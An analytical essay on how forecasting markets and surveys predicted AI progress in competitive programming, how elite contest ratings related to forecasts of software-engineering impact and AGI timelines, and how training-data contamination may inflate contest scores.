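| Date | Price of Yes | Traders | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 69% | 3 | 72 |
| 31 January 2025 | 42% | 6 | 184 |
| July 2025 | 25% | 25 | 2,269 |

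In April, between the last two rows, it stood at 68%. That was close to the 69% for a rating of 4000 or more, as expected for two nearly identical events. The agreement doesn't make either price reliable, because the same few people may have traded in both markets. By July, with more money at stake, Manifold traders had moved towards the forecast that turned out to be better. No published rating passed 3985 by the deadline. Under the rating formula, even a contestant rated 3455 would finish ahead of one rated 3985 in only about one of every 22 contests.

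The threshold was also flawed because the standard method gives no finite rating to a model that always comes first. An AI that won every test contest might have had no rating to announce, or one that depended on the developer's choice of formula. A question about first places would have worked better.

In early 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of having the world's number one competitive programmer by the end of the year. OpenAI published no Codeforces rating close to the best human's that year, so by that measure the prediction failed. OpenAI's systems came second in an AtCoder final in July and sixth at the IOI, then solved more problems than any human team at a university championship in September. The clearest evidence for an AI number one came in July 2026, about seven months after Altman's date.

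### Solving 80% of problems at the first try

Metaculus's long-running question *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* opened on 18 June 2021. Its web address appears to preserve an older title, "When will computers be competent programmers?". If so, the title first named the outcome people care about and was later changed to name the benchmark used as a proxy for it. That benchmark is probably APPS, a collection of programming exercises from May 2021 whose hardest tier is called "competition".

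The forecast barely moved in 2025:

| Time of forecast | Median | Lower quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18 March 2027 | 25 June 2025 | 138 |
| Early July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 31 July 2025 | 139 |
| 19 July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 21 July 2025 | 140 |
| October 2025 or later | 26 May 2027 | 27 September 2025 | 141 |

The median moved about ten weeks later over a period in which AI systems reached gold level at the IOI and beat every human team at the university championship. On 19 July, Metaculus's lower quartile, the date before which forecasters put a quarter of their probability, was just two days ahead. By October it was in the past, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may have thought that a model had met the criteria and that Metaculus would eventually backdate the result. Others may not have updated their forecasts. Only three people joined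 the forecast during those months, so the stable median is weak evidence that anyone had considered the new results and dismissed them.

It is unclear how close AI was to the threshold. In OpenAI's Codeforces test, o3's first submission was correct for 61% of the problems, even with its best-ranked program submitted first. At the university championship in September 2025, OpenAI's first answer was correct on 11 of 12 problems (92%), but that is a small sample and several models contributed. Neither result comes from the benchmark that the question probably uses, so the question could stay open for years after AI systems can do what its title describes, because nobody runs the old test.

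Forecasters did better on a question that asked for each year's score on the introductory exercises in APPS, from 2022 to 2025. Metaculus shows a median forecast of 11.9% and a result of 7.08% for what was apparently the first year, and a median of 42.5% and a result of 54.5% for the next. Both results were within the middle half of the forecasts, even though the score rose almost eightfold between them. Only six or seven people took part, so this could be luck.

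Experts seem to have underestimated AI on harder problems. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey reportedly expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reportedly solved 5 of 15, or 33%. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%, but even the low end is slightly above the forecast.

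### Resolutions that turned on wording

In December 2024, OpenAI announced three high scores for o3: a Codeforces rating of 2727, 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC, and 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Manifold's question *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* was whether any model would match all three scores using at most a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per problem. Its creator believed that o3 had used billions of tokens per puzzle.

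The creator later concluded that this figure had come from running o3 1,024 times and combining the answers. The question's premise had therefore been wrong, and o3 itself might already have met the limit. The creator considered cancelling the question but resolved it Yes on 27 December 2025 because anything else "would feel unfair to the holders". One argument in the same comment thread for leaving it open was that the o3 OpenAI released had scored slightly lower on some of the benchmarks than the version it had announced, so arguably no model had yet matched the original scores. Ten people had traded on the question. The Yes resolution is weak evidence about whether AI became cheaper to run.

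The ban on AI in live rounds had a stranger effect on Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, which asked what percentage of people on Codeforces would have a lower rating than the best AI on each of several dates. An AI counted only if it was an automated agent that read the problems and submitted its solutions through the site's programming interface, spending at most $80 on computing per contest. The creator wanted to exclude systems like AlphaCode, which made so many attempts that it might amount to a large team of humans. In June 2025 the creator added that any date for which no such agent could be found would resolve to 0%.

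By then, OpenAI had already placed o3 at the 99.8th percentile in simulated contests, but the site's ban kept any legitimate agent out of live rounds. If the market resolved to 0%, that would mean no entrant had qualified, but someone who read only the title would conclude that AI was worse at solving problems than everybody else.

### Results against the best human contestants

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main championship for university teams. At the World Finals in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the students and had five hours to solve them. It solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. Google's system started ten minutes after the students and solved 10.

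OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model, neither trained specifically for the contest. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the hardest problem took nine submissions. Willison later added that the models could run their code in an isolated environment but had no internet access. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025), a newsletter about AI, called the result "a clean victory for AI over us", but the models beat student teams, and most of the world's strongest competitive programmers finished university years ago.

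Those programmers compete at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. AtCoder has separate finals for algorithmic problems, like those on Codeforces, and for heuristic problems. In a heuristic problem, such as finding the cheapest set of delivery routes, a perfect answer is impractical to find, so contestants spend hours improving an approximate one. In July 2025, traders put the chance of an AI winning at AtCoder's finals at 25%, on a question listed beside Manifold's question about superhuman ratings. OpenAI's model finished second in the heuristic final. It worked alone for ten hours and led early on, but a veteran competitor known as FakePsyho overtook it at the last moment, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

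An AI did win a regular AtCoder heuristic contest before the next finals. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, entered its ALE-Agent in AHC058, a live contest. The agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took the lead. It then traded places with yosupo, the eventual runner-up, before taking the lead for good about half an hour later.

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems won both AtCoder finals, and the organisers gave OpenAI two awards titled "humanity surrenders". Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that FakePsyho, who had beaten the second-placed AI the year before, guessed that humans would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score in the heuristic final, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate. In the algorithmic final, the system solved all five problems in seven hours,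 including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved.

The runner-up in the algorithmic final solved three problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* describes the winning system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that lets it use more computation during the contest. The system had no internet access. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said that six months earlier the company's systems could not have solved most of the problems. A forecast of the July final based on tests of the best model available in January would have been badly wrong, and most of the questions above asked people to forecast much more than six months ahead.

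## What elite ratings did to forecasts of software-engineering impact

By March 2026, AI developers had published Codeforces ratings above those of almost every human and claimed first place in live rounds. Over the same period, several forecasts of AI's effect on software engineering moved by a year or more, some earlier and some later, but the forecasters who explained their changes cited evidence other than these results.

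### How far a rating of 2700 should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how informative a target is, by giving the new forecast once an AI has reached it. Write H for the outcome that matters and E for an AI reaching the target:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do most repository-level work within three years. She thinks an AI is 95% likely to reach a rating of 2700 along the way if that is going to happen, and 85% likely to reach it if not. When an AI gets there, her forecast should become

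0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.87 ≈ 22%.

Reaching 2700 therefore raises her forecast by about two percentage points. A miss would have changed it more, cutting it to 0.01/0.13, or about 8%. But she put the probability of a hit at 87%, so the target was likely to change her forecast only slightly.

The ratio of the two likelihoods, here 95/85 or about 1.12, determines how far the forecast moves. Raising a forecast from 20% to 50% would take a ratio of 4, for example if the target were 80% likely in one case and 20% likely in the other. The ratio can also change with the deadline. A rating of 2700 by the end of 2024 would have looked unlikely to most people whatever they believed about repositories, and reaching it that soon might have been stronger evidence than reaching it eventually.

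### Why a forecast may stay where it was

One possibility is that forecasters already expected AI to reach the rating. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of an outcome cannot exceed its earlier probability divided by the earlier probability of the event, so someone who was 87% sure of the rating and 20% sure of the outcome cannot end above 23%. Earlier forecasts of contest milestones give mixed evidence for this explanation. Metaculus forecasters expected Olympiad gold later than it came, while Manifold traders expected a higher rating for 2025 than any AI reached. One forum commenter, asked how o3 had changed their expectations, answered that they had already taken it into account because of rumours.

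Reaching a rating may also have little to do with software-engineering impact. Even a completely unexpected rating can leave the impact forecast unchanged, if it was equally likely whether or not AI was about to do most repository work. The evidence for this would be people who did not expect the rating, saw it reached, reconsidered their impact forecast and kept it. Better still, a question writer could ask for the impact forecast twice in advance, once assuming the rating is reached and once assuming it isn't, which would measure the likelihood ratio directly.

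Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research institute Epoch AI, said on the institute's podcast that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that scored 50% on a different test, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, to affect the economy much more than it did. A forecaster with that experience has good reason to react less to the next impressive score.

Finally, a forecast may be unchanged because nobody updated it. The signs of this are few new forecasters, old timestamps, and dates that have already passed. The Metaculus question about solving 80% of competition-level problems had few new forecasters and dates that had passed, but not old timestamps. Metaculus's question about yearly scores on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, closed on 29 September 2025 and then remained unresolved. An unchanged forecast on a neglected question is evidence only about the question's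 audience, not about the importance of contests.

### The Metaculus AGI questions

Two Metaculus questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have far more forecasters than any contest question. Anthony (2020) posted the one about "weakly general" AI, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder standard. The readings below come from press reports and copies of the site, so they fall at irregular intervals.

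| Date of reading | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median | General AI, middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | – |
| Undated, probably before February 2025 | – | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 |
| 30 December 2024 | October 2026 | – | – |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| About the end of October 2025 | – | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
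| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | – |

The undated reading had 1,421 forecasters and the February 2025 reading had 1,499, which suggests that the undated one came first. If so, the median date for general AI moved about 20 months earlier by late February 2025, possibly because of o1, o3 or both. The readings are too far apart to tell which. By the end of October the median date had moved more than three years later, although in those eight months AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in Informatics, finished second in an AtCoder final and outscored every team at the university championship.

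Google published Gemini 3 Deep Think's Codeforces rating of 3455 in February 2026. In Longterm Wiki's copies of pages about AI, the median forecast date was nine months earlier in March than it had been in October. This shift is consistent with the rating having an effect, but other new models came out in the same months, and by July the median had moved one month later.

The weakly general question is the clearest evidence against a link between contest ratings and forecasts. At the end of December 2024, ten days after OpenAI announced o3, its median date was nine months later than it had been in July 2023. The median was still moving later between August 2025 and July 2026, while contest scores rose to the top of the human range. Over the 19 months from the end of 2024, it moved 22 months later, leaving the expected date about three months further away than at the start.

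These questions are active, and the one about general AI gained about 400 forecasters between February 2025 and July 2026. Neglect therefore cannot explain the pattern, although some of the older forecasts in the total are surely stale. Both medians moved considerably, and for most of the period they moved in the opposite direction to contest results.

Metaculus forecasters made their largest shift before reasoning models existed and well before any AI reached an elite rating. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, their date for general AI fell from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year to July 2023. At that time, the best rating any developer had published was AlphaCode's estimated 1238.

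### A coding criterion inside an AGI question

The general-AI question does contain a programming requirement. As Longterm Wiki summarises the criteria, a qualifying system must

- pass a hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- assemble a complicated scale model of a Ferrari, or do something equivalent;
- average 90% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each;
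- solve at least 90% of problems in APPS with one attempt at each.

Metaculus limits the last requirement to the "interview-level" problems in APPS, which are a tier below its competition problems. The weakly general question involves a milder Turing test, pronoun puzzles, school mathematics and an old Atari game, but no programming.

A single system has to meet all four Metaculus criteria, so the date of general AI is the date on which the last one is met. Suppose a forecaster expects the coding criterion to be met in 2027 and the robotic one in 2032. If a model meets the coding criterion in 2025 instead, the forecast should still be 2032, unless the forecaster also takes this as a sign that robots will improve sooner. The Turing test is demanding too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, describes a two-hour conversation with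 text, images and audio files. An excellent contest result can therefore leave the question's median unchanged, even though the question includes coding problems.

### A survey that was open when o3 arrived

The best before-and-after comparison comes from a survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so it collected answers both before and after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it.

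Forecasts made after o3 were generally higher, most visibly for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best score had been 2%, and o3 reached about 24% by the survey's accounting, already more than the median early respondent had expected by the end of 2025.

That jump can't be attributed to o3's Codeforces rating. The survey had no question about contest ratings, and OpenAI announced the rating together with record scores in mathematics, visual puzzles and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. Each respondent also answered only once, so the later group may have contained more optimists. The survey shows that o3 as a whole raised forecasts of benchmark scores, but not what effect the rating alone would have had.

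The later resolutions are more useful for judging whether benchmarks and impact go together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians with what happened:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
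| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters overestimated scores on the repository benchmark and underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was outdated because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

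This result counts somewhat against the view that AI does very well on tests but disappoints in use. It also reverses an older pattern. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and slightly overestimated economic indicators. The economic error was small enough that it could be chance, and most of those questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Revenue also includes spending by customers who never write code, so neither result measures what developers ship.

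Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Much of that gap comes from how closely each thinks benchmarks track progress towards AGI, so a new contest record should move Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's.

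### Employment and overall impact

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections every year. For software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers, it projected growth of 25% for 2022–32, 17% for 2023–33 and 15% for 2024–34. It published the 17% figure in August 2024, about two weeks before o1 came out, and the 15% figure a year later, after o3. The projection fell two points between those editions, and some of that may reflect the different starting year. The larger cut, from 25% to 17%, came before o1, when the best published Codeforces result for an AI was AlphaCode 2's 85th percentile, well short of an elite rating. The latest edition still implies growth of about 1.4% a year, which suggests the agency doesn't expect AI to do most of the work.

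The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, and most of them barely changed their forecasts of AI's overall effect on society. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 74% of participants in the eighth wave were within one point of their first forecast on the survey's impact scale. Another 15% had gone up by more than a point, and 11% had gone down by more than a point. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

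So the claim that forecasts hardly changed fits the employment projections and most of this panel, but it is wrong for the AGI questions and for people who specifically forecast the automation of coding.

### How the *AI 2027* authors forecast a superhuman coder

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research, beginning with the programming. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when that first step, a superhuman coder, would arrive. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers. Neither of their two forecasting methods uses a contest rating as an input.

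The simpler method extends a trend in time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had found that this length was doubling every few months. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, with a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. That is 1,000 times longer and takes ten doublings:

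10 × 4.5 months = 45 months, which ends in December 2028.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which the authors thought nearly as likely, the total falls to about 29 months, ending in August 2027. Their full model also accounts for faster research once AI helps with it, the cost of running AI, and the delay between a company's internal and public models. Lifland thought the required horizon on METR's type of task was closer to ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

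The other method starts when AI saturates RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that METR built to resemble work at AI companies, and then adds up the time needed to cross a list of gaps. The authors had first tried to work out what a system that does well on short, clean tasks would still lack. Their median estimates, in months at the 2024 pace of progress, stand beside those of FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters:

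| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming 30 times faster and cheaper | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
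| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

To cross the codebase gap, an AI must be able to change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 lines, given clear instructions and tests. The previous step requires at most 10,000 changed lines in files totalling 20,000. Lifland judged the increase equivalent to making the project four times larger, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, that would take six months, which he halved to three because nothing else about the task gets harder. FutureSearch objected that there were few data points, and that a system might have to understand a million lines to make the right change.

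By this account, codebases are a modest obstacle, making up about 7% of the sum of Lifland's medians and 15% of FutureSearch's. FutureSearch put more weight on working without tests or precise instructions, both of which a contest problem supplies. Lifland explained his own estimate of that gap by writing that progress on tasks that are easy to check had kept surprising him, with "some corresponding real-world impact but less than I would have expected". That lesson, which Adamczewski also drew from GPQA, led Lifland to add months to the forecast for a specific missing skill.

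### What changed those dates afterwards

In May 2025 Lifland revised the model. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the method with gaps. He hadn't seen any new benchmark result. Most of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, which added 13 months to the first forecast and 8 to the second. Since a forecast can move by a year and a half because its author corrected the model, a shift that follows a contest record shouldn't be credited to the record without a stated reason.

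The next large revision, published with its reasons in April 2026, was AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It brought forward the expected date of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

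The update lists a new version of METR's measurements, results for three recent models, and a faster doubling time. Kokotajlo had assumed 5.5 months per doubling and now assumes 4, while Lifland assumed 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The update also mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after release.

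Google's 3455 and GrandCode's wins in live rounds both date from the same quarter, but the forecasters gave neither as a reason for changing their dates. This is the best evidence that elite ratings carried little weight with people who were actively updating. The forecasters were paying close attention and changed their dates by a year and a half, so inattention or a general reluctance to update can't explain the omission. They may still have absorbed contest results indirectly, through a general impression of how good the models were.

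By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons too, since nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need. It added two other starting points for its forecasts, revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growth from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast for an automated coder is spring 2028.

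The result depends heavily on today's uplift. The same calculation gives about 13 months with the factor of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and about 45 months with the 1.04 at the low end of METR's measurements. METR considers its figures too low, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) adds that developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Uplift is still an informative target, because two plausible estimates of it lead to forecasts almost three years apart.

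### What each explanation predicts

Three explanations are common for why high ratings gave forecasters so little information about software work. The first is contamination, meaning that test problems or their solutions were in the model's training data. The second is that contest skill is narrow. The third is that contest tasks contain no codebase, so a model could solve them without the surrounding knowledge that real work requires. More than one explanation may be true, and they predict different results.

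| Measurement | Contamination | Narrow skill | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems written after the training cutoff | Scores drop sharply | Scores hold up | Scores hold up |
| Repository tasks, same model, with full access to the files | Scores drop on new issues | Scores are poor | Scores are good |
| Effect on what developers ship | Little, since the ability was never there | Little, until training covers other skills | Grows once models work well inside codebases |

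Contamination is the easiest explanation to test, because a model that relied on memorised solutions should do worse on new problems. The test compares the same model, with the same tools and number of attempts, on equally difficult problems from before and after its training cutoff. If a model rated 2700 on old rounds is still near 2700 on new ones, memorised solutions cannot account for its rating.

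If contest skill is narrow, a single model should do well on new contest problems and badly on repository tasks, even when given every relevant file. Training it further on contests should raise its rating and leave its repository score roughly unchanged. The difference may depend on how easily someone can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years, provided that the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. For 90% success, it forecasts a horizon of hours or days. Contest solutions are easy to check, so a top rating would fit that forecast without implying much about the rest of software engineering.

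If the trouble is missing context, the model is capable enough but lacks information about the particular system, its users and its history. Its scores should rise when it can search the files, run the code and read past discussions. Software-engineering impact should follow with some delay, as companies connect models to their codebases, and its timing should match improvements in repository work more closely than contest results. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, said on the same podcast as Adamczewski that AI had not automated the software engineering profession, but that engineers now spent much more of their time delegating and managing than writing code. Under this explanation, the largest gains should come in tasks that developers can hand over along with all the context the model needs.

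## First explanation: the problems had been seen in training

Contamination would explain the weak link between contest ratings and software work if models owed their high ratings largely to memory. The argument runs as follows:

1. Old contest problems and their solutions are public.
2. Developers train models on them.
3. Scores on old contests therefore overstate how well a model solves problems it has never met.
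4. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that the model can do new work.

Nobody seriously disputes that solutions to Codeforces problems are public and that AI developers seek them out for training. After a round, anyone can read the contestants' programs, and the organisers usually post an "editorial" explaining the solutions. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng et al.) collected 571 recent problems, 536 of which already had official solutions. Google trained AlphaCode 2 on a collection that included 30 million human-written programs.

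The before-and-after comparison above can test the third step. The fourth holds only if the overstatement is large, because a model that drops from 2700 on old rounds to 2600 on new ones is still better than almost every human contestant. The argument also applies only to ratings calculated from rounds that the model could have seen.

### GPT-4 before and after its cutoff

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, with training data that mostly ended in September 2021. The engineer Horace He soon tried it on easy Codeforces problems from before and after that cutoff. It did far better on the old problems and failed all ten recent ones.

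Ten problems is a small sample, since a model with a 25% chance of solving each one would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. But other researchers then ran GPT-4 on a wider range of Codeforces problems and found that its success rate fell steeply on problems published after September 2021, at every difficulty level and for every problem type, so He's result was not just bad luck.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond*, looked for a more specific sign of memorization. They used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from Project Euler, a site of mathematical problems that usually have a single number as the answer. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough measure of how many copies might have been in a model's training data. They estimated how this count and the problem's difficulty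 affected the share of tests a model's answer passed, separately for problems from before and after the training cutoff.

If GPT-4 remembered solutions, it should do better on widely copied problems only when they are older than its training cutoff. If those problems were just more conventional, it should do better on them both before and after the cutoff. On Codeforces, GPT-4 did better on widely copied problems from before the cutoff, and the advantage disappeared for later ones. It scored lower on harder problems in both periods. This is good evidence of memory, though newer problems have had less time to spread across GitHub, which makes any advantage harder to detect. The advantage also can't be converted into rating points, because a program can pass more of the tests and still fail the problem.

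GPT-4 performed at or above human level on 100 problems posted after October 2022 on LeetCode, a site where people practise for job interviews. But some of these problems may have circulated for years before they were posted, because users often post questions that someone has already been asked in an interview. The essay *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* warned that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on its training data, but it treated comparing models with people on human exams as the bigger problem.

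### The dispute over AlphaCode 2

When Google presented AlphaCode 2 in December 2023, one example it gave was the system's solution to "The Maximum Prefix", a problem rated 3200 that only 21 people had solved during the round. The problem's editorial had been online for about eight months by then.

Horace He, who posts on Codeforces as Chilli, found the accounts Google had used for testing and reconstructed the evaluation from their public submissions. He estimated AlphaCode 2's rating at about 1650. Apart from "The Maximum Prefix", which is rated 3200, the hardest problems it solved were rated 2200, 2100, 1800 and 1700. By the rating formula, a contestant rated 1650 would solve a problem rated 3200 about once in 7,500 tries. In the same round as "The Maximum Prefix", AlphaCode 2 needed seven submissions for the second problem.

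Other Codeforces users compared the program with the editorial and found that the main loops were almost identical and some of the variable names were the same. Six programs picked at random from the live contest had quite different structures. One user replied that the solution is so short that some independent versions were bound to look alike.

Rémi Leblond, who worked on AlphaCode 2, replied that his team had searched the general training data for the problem, its solutions and its editorial, and found nothing. The competition data used for further training ended well before the contest, and the model could solve the problem only after that training. Its success rate per program was several orders of magnitude lower than on problems it had trained on. He said the submissions looked alike because the team had sent in many variants of one successful solution while debugging.

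The success rate is the strongest point in this reply. A system that had memorized the editorial should produce correct programs often. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* describes a system that searches through up to a million programs, so it may generate a correct one very rarely and still select it. The searches of the training data are less conclusive because they could miss a paraphrase or a copy on a foreign-language blog. One user suspected a Chinese blog.

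Nobody outside Google could repeat the checks, so the dispute was never settled. He had other reservations about the evaluation. It took place in October and November, but the latest of its twelve contests was from June, the list skipped some rounds, and Codeforces had declared one of the contests unrated halfway through. He accepted the results for his estimate and asked for a live test. A leak of "The Maximum Prefix" would have affected only one of the twelve contests, so its effect on the average rating would have been limited. It would have mattered much more for the claim that AlphaCode 2 could solve problems at the level of the best humans.

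### How large the gap was for later models

In *ELABORATION*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on a much larger scale, using 8,320 problems that Codeforces and AtCoder published between October 2011 and November 2024. They split the problems at each model's cutoff. With five attempts at each problem, four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) solved an average of 52.9% of the possibly seen problems and 42.3% of the unseen ones. With a single attempt, the averages across these four and eight open models were 32.6% and 23.3%.

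The rating formula can roughly convert this gap into rating points. If every problem at one level had the same difficulty, a model's rating would exceed that difficulty by 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share it solves. For middle problems, the odds p/(1 − p) fall from 1.22 to 0.59, a factor of about 2.05, which corresponds to a drop of 400 × log₁₀(2.05), or about 125 points.

| Difficulty | Possibly seen problems solved | Unseen problems solved | Rough difference in rating |
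|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83.4% | 80.0% | 40 |
| Middle | 54.9% | 37.3% | 125 |
| Hard | 20.3% | 9.7% | 150 |
| Average | 52.9% | 42.3% | – |

Each level mixes problems of different difficulty, so the true differences are probably somewhat larger. A gap of this size could change the outcome of a forecasting question with a threshold of 2700, but it could not raise an average contestant's rating to grandmaster level. Yang and colleagues suggest that a substantial part of the models' performance may come from memory, but the four commercial models kept about four fifths of their score on unseen problems.

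Memorization may not explain the whole gap either. The overall figures average the three difficulty levels equally, so a shift from easy to hard problems over the years can't explain it, but problems within a level may have become harder. Difficulty labels depend largely on how well contestants do, so if contestants improve, a problem labelled "hard" in 2024 will be harder than one labelled "hard" in 2014. Contest styles also change, and a model that has learned the techniques common in older rounds has a legitimate advantage on those problems even if it remembers no particular solution.

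Results from mathematics competitions show how hard it is to separate these causes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that three reasoning models scored higher on olympiad problems from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, with a difference of about one point out of seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advantage was consistent on the International Mathematical Olympiad but mixed or reversed on some other competitions. If the models simply remembered old problems, they should have scored higher on the older problems in every competition, unless differences in difficulty hid the effect.

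Exposure to a problem also does not guarantee that a model can solve it. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming*, tested two models on 315 Codeforces problems from the training portion of CodeContests, a public dataset older than either model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 91.4% of the easy problems but only 28.6% of those rated above 1900, and GPT-4o solved 61.9% and 9.5%. The marking was lenient, with at most three public tests per problem. A limit of 2,048 tokens on each answer may have cut short the models' reasoning, but it should have left room for a program that a model had memorized. AlphaCode 2, by contrast, solved nearly all the problems in its own training set. Models seem to remember contest problems much better when they are deliberately trained on them than when the problems just happen to appear in general web text, though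 the comparison is loose because these are different systems.

### How testers keep problems unseen

The simplest defence is to use contests held after the training cutoff, as OpenAI did for o3. This relies on the developer's stated date, which may be only approximate. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Some developers give no date. Nine of the twenty models that Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tested for *LiveCodeBench Pro* are listed without a cutoff. For those nine, they checked instead that the developer had released the model before the problems appeared, which is safer.

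A contest held after the training cutoff can also contain an old idea. Experienced Codeforces testers look for duplicates, but they cannot know every problem ever written. Developers can also check with an embedding search. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer computes one for each test problem, finds the closest documents in the training data, and has someone inspect the matches. This catches rewordings that a search for identical strings would miss.

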